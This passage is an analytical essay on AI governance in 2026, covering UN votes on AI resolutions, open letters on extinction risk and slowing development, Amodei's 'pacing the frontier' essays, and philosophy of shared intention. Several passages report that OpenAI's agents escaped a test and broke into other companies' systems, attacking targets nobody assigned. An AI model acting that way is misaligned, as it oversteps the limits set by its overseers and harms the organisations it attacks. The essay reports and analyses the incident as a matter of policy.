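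The Council returned to a related subject in November. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) notes, in a link to another story, that Microsoft executive Frederick Humphries told the Council that attackers now typically had a working attack less than 24 hours after a software weakness was discovered. Repeated meetings like these can keep ambassadors informed, but a warning does not oblige them to propose a resolution.

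### The divided vote of November 2026

That autumn, Russia proposed a resolution to support the Panel and the Dialogue after their first year. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic development, approved it on 24 November, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and China among the states that voted for it.

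The vote was 79 to 57. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) gives 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, gives 47. EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions in a vote on trade that day, so it may have confused the two. The 79 states in favour were about two-fifths of the UN's members and, on either count of abstentions, fewer than half of the delegations that took part. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, nevertheless claimed that most delegations had rejected attempts to delay important decisions.

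The draft affirmed the UN's central role in discussions of AI and covered technology transfer, linguistic and cultural diversity, and "digital sovereignty", a state's control over its own digital systems. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Russian state media, presents the draft as opposing an AI monopoly by a few countries and corporations. Chumakov blamed opposition to the draft on Western governments that did not want to share technology or pay for development.

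The opponents gave other reasons too. The United States said that the draft favoured some technologies over others, and RAPSI reports that critics complained during the negotiations about too much emphasis on open-source AI. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that Russia was trying to influence a separate review of the Global Digital Compact before the real discussions started. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, raised mainly procedural objections. The EU and the United States voted the same way, although the EU had welcomed the Panel and the United States had called it an overreach.

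The states on the other side also differed among themselves. Mexico voted for the draft but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue. Its complaint was fair, since the resolution was meant to support developing countries, and the lack of money followed directly from the Assembly's decision to create the bodies without new funds.

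The Second Committee had approved the draft resolution, and the General Assembly was due to consider it in December, but Vedomosti reported in its headline that the Assembly had already adopted it. The committee only recommends texts to the Assembly, as a UN General Assembly report from the previous year's session shows. The Assembly usually confirms the texts the committee approves, because every UN member also sits on the committee.

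Recorded votes show more clearly than consensus when a government changes its position. In 2024 another committee backed a resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted for it. A year later the United States voted against a similar resolution, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States said the text risked leading to centralized global control of an important technology.

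In the same session the committee approved a draft on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with France, Russia and the United States among those against. The United States opposed it even though the American president and his Chinese counterpart had affirmed a closely related principle, human control over nuclear weapons, in 2024. Delegations made 160 requests for votes on drafts or parts of them that session, according to the United Nations account, so at least in disarmament they no longer conceal most of their disagreements by adopting texts by consensus.

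An appeal to open treaty talks seems to have had even less effect than these votes. At a New York forum that Aguirre's institute cosponsored in September 2026, ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin that November. In late November, 72news.ru reported that UN talks on regulating AI-based weapons had been put off until 2028.

### Whether the new bodies can interpret and update the texts

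The best argument for UN resolutions on AI is that they created institutions that can keep working after the speeches end. A general call for trustworthy AI in 2024 could not take account of agents breaking into other companies' computers in 2026, but the Panel could study that incident within weeks. Without the Compact and the resolution that followed it, governments would probably have no scientific body on AI that most of the world helped create.

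The Panel can update the evidence much better than it can settle what the texts require. A company unsure whether its model is "safe, secure and trustworthy" can read the Panel's report, but it cannot ask the Panel for a ruling. The members' independence also makes their reports easier for governments to ignore. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which is slow but makes the findings awkward to disown. The August 2025 resolution does not provide for such approval of the AI Panel's reports, so its members can work faster and write more bluntly.

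Governments have kept most of the power to revise the texts. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, are to consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that begins that September. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. The EU's objection to Russia's draft was partly about these talks, because a resolution that passed first could give its sponsors an early advantage in negotiating the wording. The dispute suggests that diplomats think the review could have consequences.

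An international institution of the kind the Call proposes would need more than a vote in the General Assembly. The nearest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which President Eisenhower proposed to the Assembly in December 1953 and which was established in 1957. Its inspectors work under agreements that states have accepted. Eisenhower led the country with the most advanced nuclear programme and could offer other countries materials and technology in return for their cooperation. The Call's first signatories lead none of the countries with the most advanced AI, and they have less to offer.

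The 20 states could still start on something smaller in 2027. When governments meet for the consultations on priority areas, these states could propose a definition of a serious AI incident and a deadline for reporting one. They could apply both to companies in their own markets without waiting for the United States or China to agree.

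## Joint statements by scientists, employees and executives on extinction risk and pace

Since 2023, many scientists, employees and executives have signed joint statements about how dangerous AI could become and how fast companies should develop it. They cannot vote in the UN General Assembly or sign a summit declaration for a government. Signatories speak only for themselves, so a statement matters only if it leads them, or someone with more power, to act differently.

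### A pause nobody took and a priority many accepted

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered all the main developers. They wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly.

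No major developer paused. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so the leading company could have honoured the letter for months without changing its plans. Other companies would have struggled to tell which systems the letter covered, since OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size secret. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier in the month the letter was published.

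The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter. Two months later, all three signed a one-sentence statement, organized by the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement sets a priority without specifying any action, so an executive could sign it and still believe that the best way to reduce the risk was to build powerful AI before somebody more careless did.

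Organizers of later statements have faced the same trade-off. A specific request gives companies direction, but it is also something each company can refuse.

| Statement | What it asks for | Who should act | Support from leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training models more powerful than GPT-4 | AI companies, or governments if the companies refuse | No chief executive of the three leading companies |
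| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | Treating extinction risk as a global priority | Nobody in particular | Chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines, and a third of research budgets for safety | Developers and governments | Mainly academics signed |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | An enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 | Governments | Senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Z.ai as a company |
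| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Nobody named | No chief executive of a leading developer |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible | The American government | More than 1,200 employees, with OpenAI and Anthropic endorsing it |

### What a statement can do without authority

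When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, it explained that people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. It hoped that a short statement would make this easier and create common knowledge of how many experts were worried. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, nearly half of those who replied had already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. But the replies were anonymous, so a researcher who read the results still did not know whether colleagues or managers were among the worried, whereas the statement listed its signatories by name.

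Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a contract with the American defence department. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place. The employees wrote that officials were trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. The letter could make the employees' views common knowledge, but the executives who negotiated contracts might disagree with them.

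There is less evidence that statements make it easier to speak out. A blogger who missed the chance to sign "Pacing the Frontier" because of a vacation published *We Should Slow Down* in August 2026, wanting to come out "categorically in favor" of the letter. The blogger worried that competition and debt would push companies to rush, but does not claim to have been afraid to speak out before the letter appeared, and one blog post cannot show how many others were.

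Officials have found the statements useful to quote. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Rishi Sunak quoted it the following month in a speech a few days before the Bletchley summit. But Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies six days before the sentence appeared, and the government's account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats, so the sentence probably gave him a better argument for a policy he was forming anyway.

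The pause letter may have had more effect in Brussels than in Silicon Valley. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act cited it in their own letter. They thought parts of it alarmist but shared its main concern, promised rules for very powerful AI, and called for a global summit. Parliament had already been discussing general-purpose AI, but the pause letter may have given lawmakers a reason to move faster.

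### Red lines with a deadline

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced more demanding texts than the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, opposed AI that improves itself without human approval. It also called on developers to prove that their systems would not cross its red lines, using methods that could include rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematics. The statement called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

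Outsiders could check a figure of one third if companies published their budgets, but no leading developer has publicly committed to it. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a smaller share, a fifth of the computing power it had then secured, to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later. The Beijing statement has had more visible influence on other statements. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, cites it as a precedent.

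More than 300 prominent people have signed the Call, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. They want governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with the red lines in operation and strong enforcement in place by then. The organizers do not endorse any particular red line, though they give examples ranging from AI control of nuclear weapons to AI that deceives people into thinking it is human. As with the extinction sentence, being less specific allows wider agreement, since people who disagree about which acts to prohibit can still agree that some should be prohibited.

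The Chinese developer Z.ai signed the Call as an organization, asking governments to hold every advanced developer to shared thresholds. It had promised in Seoul to publish thresholds of its own but had not done so.

The campaign's website lists steps, smaller than the full agreement, that governments could take by the deadline. They could endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and define them at the UN's Global Dialogue in July. By the end of the year, the General Assembly could begin work on a resolution inviting negotiations, or ministers from willing states could launch treaty talks. The New Delhi declaration contained no red lines, and the Dialogue's rules provide only for a summary by its co-chairs. By the end of November, governments had taken neither of the final two steps.

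Several governments have gone partway in this direction. The leaders who signed the Call for Control in September wanted to explore creating an institution that would act when AI crossed a capability threshold. This comes closest to a coalition of willing states. The campaign's examples also include a ban on systems that nobody can shut down immediately after losing control of them. The shutdown mechanisms that ten companies promised in Paris fall short of such a ban because they cover only models within the companies' control.

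Autonomous weapons were another of the campaign's examples, and diplomats had been discussing them for more than a decade. Seven countries proposed opening negotiations on rules for these weapons at a conference in Geneva in November. Because the 128 member states decide by consensus, any one could block the proposal. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had also wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

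Two days later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres set a new deadline, asking governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The framework would have independent oversight, but WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) describes comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from incidents rather than prohibitions. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so someone else will have to press for it. US President Donald Trump is unlikely to help. He told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports.

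There is no agreement on red lines, but the campaigners should still get some credit for setting a date. It makes failure easier to identify than it is for the goal of treating extinction as a global priority, which has no deadline. The campaigners report six workshops, where participants repeatedly identified the same six areas of risk, and contacts with diplomats from more than 20 countries. These could make a later negotiation easier, though governments have not yet begun one.

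### From a ban to tools for slowing down

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 returned to calling for a specific action, a prohibition. Its signatories ranged from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, but no chief executive of a leading developer signed. A company that plans to build superintelligence could hardly have signed without changing its plans.

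"Pacing the Frontier" used wording that many more employees could accept. More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including some senior executives, had signed it by the day after it appeared on 28 July 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories were asking for the ability to slow down if necessary, without requiring any company to slow down first.

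OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years, partly because he had not known such a letter could get so much support. His reaction shows how a letter can change expectations. Before July, an employee who wanted a slowdown might have thought few people at other companies agreed.

The endorsements are weak evidence that either company changed its mind, because asking the government to help build tools for an optional slowdown is consistent with what both had said before. In early June, Anthropic had written that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules, and that decisions about the pace of innovation should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group", as The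 Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

The letter also came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that society might need time to adapt to new capabilities. The break-in probably helped the organizers collect signatures and made it harder for executives to refuse to endorse the letter.

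### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the employees, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) gives two reasons why he had become more worried: AI had been advancing faster since mid-year, partly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had given them. It does not list the employees' letter as a reason.

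His plan had three steps:

- Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever others did. Evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei thought some of this would need an exemption from American competition law.
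- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Only the first step was unconditional, and admitting evaluators does not slow anything by itself. The slowdown depended on other companies and governments.

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. The next day he added that companies need not wait for new laws or a competition exemption to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's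 data centres, which gave him a commercial reason to be friendly. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work, as Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports. He connected the essay to his company's proposal for an industry standards body.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His position leaves each company to decide when to delay its models.

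Of these four, only Altman made a new promise that outsiders could check, and it covered the evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly notes that neither he nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

Governments were more hostile. Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Beijing had some reason to read it that way, because Amodei also backed restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

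The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as hoping that a slowdown might give safety work "an extra year or two". But he wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That is a weakness in the plan, because a slowdown of a year or two would use up the whole lead unless China slowed too or the chip restrictions held it back a great deal.

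The New Indian Express applies a model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute to this problem. The model has a leader and a laggard, and in one of its four possible outcomes the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Avoiding this outcome requires the laggard to fear catastrophe more, and cutting its supply of chips does not achieve that. If that is right, Amodei should have devoted more of his essay to sharing evidence of danger with Beijing. The model simplifies a great deal, but its conclusion is reasonable, since a government that feels shut out of a technology may become more determined to acquire it.

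A speed limit on AI that improves itself would also be harder to verify than the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles, which were Amodei's main comparison. Satellites could count missile launchers but cannot see what a data centre is doing, though evaluators working inside it could.

### Which promises the companies kept

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the companies with letting evaluators in but judges that they have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. So the promise has changed what happens inside at least one company, though less than its original wording implied. A published report that embarrassed Anthropic would be better evidence that the evaluators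 are independent.

Anthropic also announced three steps that it had not promised in September. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also held back some model launches. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) adds that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

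The delay is the most interesting of these because a company could lose much of its lead by waiting. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises several good objections. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. The company decides for itself when its security is good enough to resume. Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn, including new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November.

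The same critic also found the best evidence that the delay was real. In a filing to US financial regulators on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it would postpone training by more than a month to protect its models from theft. Companies can face legal action for false statements in such filings, so Anthropic had a strong reason to tell the truth. But the filing also makes it less clear that the September essay caused the delay, because the risk of theft would have been a reason to wait even if Amodei had never written about pace.

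Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of every leading developer, according to Tech Trenches. The difference makes sense if Anthropic is in an assurance game, because it would lose more by waiting alone than if its rivals had to wait too. The 14-day wait also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

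OpenAI's clearest slowdown came before the essay. The Indian Express reports that the company paused training of its latest model for a little more than two weeks after its agents' attack. The attack had embarrassed the company, and it explains the pause better than any statement does.

### Signing and racing at the same time

Executives invite suspicion when they warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the industry should not police itself. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leading company, and the economist George Stigler argued half a century ago that industries usually obtain regulation for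 their own benefit.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list by the critic Nathan Calvin. It includes about $500 billion in deals for computing power, an in-house chip design team, the dropped promise to pause, and a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Amodei replied with his own list, which includes the delayed release of Mythos and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them.

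A company that races may still be sincere, because in an assurance game companies race until they expect the others to stop. Outsiders can learn more from what a company gives up and from its support for laws that would bind it than from its signature. Amodei's support for such laws has become somewhat more convincing. By November he wanted a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and he argued that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

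Employees' signatures do not bind their employers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, both signed the call for red lines, but neither signature committed his company to one. More than 1,200 employees could threaten to leave if their companies refused to slow down, but the July signatories made no such threat.

Joint statements may have more influence through recruitment. Amodei tells new staff who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few people do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job. Even so, companies compete hard for skilled researchers, and they can see from a public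 list of signatories which of those researchers want a slowdown.

### Extinction and present harms

Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who together wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, made this argument within days of the pause letter. They wrote that the letter focused on imagined minds while companies exploited workers, copied people's work without consent and concentrated power. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their data and answer for what their products did.

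Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments, a total of 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about the public, but it is less reassuring about officials, who have limited time and staff and did change topics between one AI summit and the next.

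Organizers have also begun to combine concerns about present harms and loss of control. The red-lines campaigners include child safety, mass surveillance and AI systems impersonating people among their examples, and the break-ins of 2026 were both a present harm and a warning about loss of control. A rule requiring companies to report such incidents promptly would serve people with either concern.

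## Whether signatories who share the words share a purpose

People can support a rule on reporting AI incidents for different reasons, and the signatories of many AI texts likewise have different reasons for signing. Philosophers who study joint action have tried to define when several people share an intention rather than merely have similar ones. Their answers help show how much signatories must agree before they can act on a text together.

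### When several people share an intention

The American philosopher John Searle imagined people scattered around a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers might make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. An onlooker could see no difference, but only the dancers are acting together.

Having the same goal is not enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells another of Searle's examples, in which business-school graduates have all learned Adam Smith's theory that people help humanity by pursuing their own interests. Each sets out to get rich, partly to help humanity, and believes the others are doing the same, but they are not working together. Searle thought they would be if they had made a pact on graduation day to help humanity in this way. Without a pact, several AI companies resemble these graduates. They say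 they are building AI for everyone's benefit, and each seems to think this will go best if it stays ahead.

Michael Bratman developed a more exact account, which the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro sets out as a list of conditions. According to Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, two people share an intention to cook dinner on Bratman's account if:

- each intends that the two of them cook dinner
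- each intends that they do it because of both people's intentions, and through plans that fit together
- all of this is common knowledge between them.

Bratman calls intentions that refer to one another in this way "interlocking". One cook cannot satisfy these intentions by forcing the other's hands to chop the vegetables, because the dinner has to come about partly through the other's own intention. Their plans also have to be compatible. If one cook means to add water to the pan and the other secretly replaces it with wine, they have not cooked the dinner they planned together. They can disagree at first, as long as both are prepared to adjust.

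Bratman does not require the cooks to have the same reasons. Politicians from rival parties can pass a law together even if each finds the other's motives unacceptable. Similarly, two governments might both want AI incidents reported, one to protect its companies and the other to avoid a war. But if one planned to keep AI safe by staying ahead and the other by catching up, their plans could not both succeed.

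David Velleman objected to Bratman's account that to intend something is to settle that it will happen, and nobody can settle what another person will do. He suggested that each person intends to act on condition that the others do. Critics replied that if every intention depends on the others, it is just as reasonable for everyone to do nothing. Bratman answers that people can intend a joint action if they can reasonably predict that the others will join in. AI companies often lack the confidence to make that prediction about each other.

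Margaret Gilbert argues for a stricter test in *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert, 2009), where people share an intention only when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". This commitment creates obligations, so if Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack strides ahead, Sue is entitled to complain. Jack cannot cancel the commitment alone, and *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) still holds that anyone who wants to leave early needs the others' agreement.

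Governments make declarations non-binding partly so that they can withdraw without anyone's consent. By Gilbert's test, many signatories may therefore share no intention. But other philosophers find her rule about withdrawal too strong, and some would let a participant withdraw alone if circumstances changed. Her point about complaints fits declarations better. The Helsinki Final Act was not a treaty, but its signatories could cite it when another signatory jailed dissidents.

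Public agreement can also be a sham. In Kopec and Miller's counterexample to Gilbert's account, a wartime government asks for volunteers to build a bridge. The volunteers all promise one another to do their part, but each is secretly a conscientious objector who means to sabotage the work. They have publicly committed to building the bridge, yet it would be odd to say that they intend to build it. An AI company that signed a pledge only to slow its rivals would be a little like one of these volunteers.

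A group can even adopt a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose three states are deciding whether to create an AI inspectorate, and each would support one only if it were necessary, affordable and trustworthy.

| | Necessary? | Affordable? | Trustworthy? | Create it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| State B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| State C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
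| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If three parties vote separately on each question that bears on creating an inspectorate, their answers can imply that they should create it even though all three oppose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same puzzle with colleagues deciding whether to take a train. Diplomats who negotiate a text paragraph by paragraph could run into a similar problem. A final vote on the whole text would usually expose it, but adoption by consensus might not.

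### Whether large groups need someone in charge

Bratman and Gilbert mostly had small groups of willing people in mind. Shapiro objects that modern life depends on large groups whose members often do not care about the result. In his example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do what he tells them. Baker scrapes the old paint off Abel's house and Charlie puts on the new coat. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting, and Baker says he doesn't mind because he will be paid anyway. If Charlie changes his mind and finishes, the two have intentionally painted the house together, though neither intended that the two of them paint it.

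Shapiro concludes that people acting together need a shared plan. Somebody must have designed it at least partly for the group, and in a large group most members must accept it, which includes letting the others do their parts. They must also follow the plan and settle their conflicts peacefully and openly, and everyone must know that these conditions are met. This is encouraging for people drafting texts about AI, because a company could follow a plan without caring about its purpose.

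But he also argues that many large ventures are unlikely to succeed without authority. Members who do not care about the result have no reason to fill gaps in the plan or to replace someone who leaves. Bargaining over every conflict takes time and gets harder with more people, whereas someone with authority can settle a dispute by giving an order.

His concern about size applies only partly to AI. He points out that most Microsoft employees have never heard of one another, so they cannot base their intentions on one another's. The leading AI developers, however, know who their rivals are. He also imagines three friends planning a party that any two of them could throw, so no one friend is essential. But if one careless AI developer could cause a catastrophe, restraint requires every capable developer to cooperate.

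Lack of commitment is a bigger problem. Baker and Charlie were indifferent to the painting, but Abel paid them. An AI company that delays a model loses money, and usually nobody pays it to wait. Shapiro notes that uncommitted people tend to need detailed instructions. But negotiators often win over reluctant signatories with looser phrases, such as "where appropriate" in the Paris declaration of November 2026.

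Shapiro's own examples show that people can act together without a common purpose even when no one uses authority over them. A parent asks two children to pick up their toys and makes it clear that this is a request. Each child does so to please the parent and hopes the other will not. They have still cleaned the room together. Governments and customers can influence AI companies in a similar way, since companies want contracts and a good reputation.

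In *Structural Injustice and Massively Shared Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher argues that large, unorganized groups can often act collectively. This seems most plausible for actions like a boycott, where each extra participant helps and a few absentees do little harm. It is harder to believe for a pause in AI development if a single company could ruin it.

### Whether an intention survives an election

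A state's intention has to outlast the officials who formed it. Shapiro explains that this is possible inside a government because officials have agreed to obey the office rather than the person. An American president's orders therefore remain in force under the next president until somebody repeals them.

Declarations do not have this advantage. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, because American agencies would otherwise have had to keep following it. The Bletchley Declaration gave American agencies no orders, so he did not need to revoke it. Three weeks later his vice president refused to sign the next summit text. The American institute for testing AI survived, but unlike a declaration, it had staff, a budget and work that the new administration wanted to continue.

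A change of government explains only part of the American record. The same administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year after refusing to sign in Paris, and it opposed the appointment of a UN scientific panel that it had let the General Assembly create.

Some purposes survive a change of government. In 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and two years later Trump's treasury secretary announced a broader understanding with Xi about military AI. A new government may readily drop its predecessor's text but adopt the same purpose when it can present that purpose as its own. Xi has led China throughout, so his government has had fewer reversals to explain.

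### The case for vague wording

Governments would sign very little if they had to agree on their reasons first. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended agreeing on a decision without agreeing on the theory behind it, as judges with different philosophies can often do. Two people can also support protecting an endangered species, one because God created it and the other because it might yield a medicine. Leaving the reasons unsettled saves time and lets people continue to respect each other. The losing side also loses only the decision, not an argument about its deepest beliefs.

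Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Researchers worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its long-term dangers often treated one another as rivals. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups cooperate on policies they both wanted while keeping their different views.

Negotiators also have good practical reasons to leave some words open. AI changes quickly, and a precise rule written in 2023 might not have covered the agents that broke into companies' systems in 2026. If negotiators postpone a dispute, new evidence or a new government might later resolve it.

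Sunstein distinguished between two kinds of incomplete agreement. People may agree on a result but not on the theory behind it, as when they support protecting endangered species for different reasons. Or they may agree on a principle but not on what follows from it, like people who all think murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. AI declarations are usually the second kind. Every signatory accepts that AI should be safe or remain under human control, but each decides separately what this forbids. Sunstein's best argument, which is about judges, therefore supports adopting a specific rule with no explanation attached, which is closer to the opposite of a typical declaration.

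Vague principles also hide incompatible plans. Signatories may discover the conflict only when a company has a valuable model ready to release, which is when they have the most to lose by compromising. Constitutions work despite their many vague principles, but they have courts to interpret them. A vague declaration is more useful if its signatories have agreed where and when they will try to make it precise.

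### Two accounts of the September summit

The United States and China had a chance to do this in 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). Xi came to Washington in September and said, on the day he met Trump at the White House, that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that Trump, who had dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax", wanted to "leave it exactly where it is".

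The two governments then described the results differently. According to the American account, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. According to the Chinese account, summarized in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), they could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent the technology's misuse and abuse. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents.

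| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| What the talks are for | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | Jointly preventing misuse and abuse |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | China respects the American phrase |
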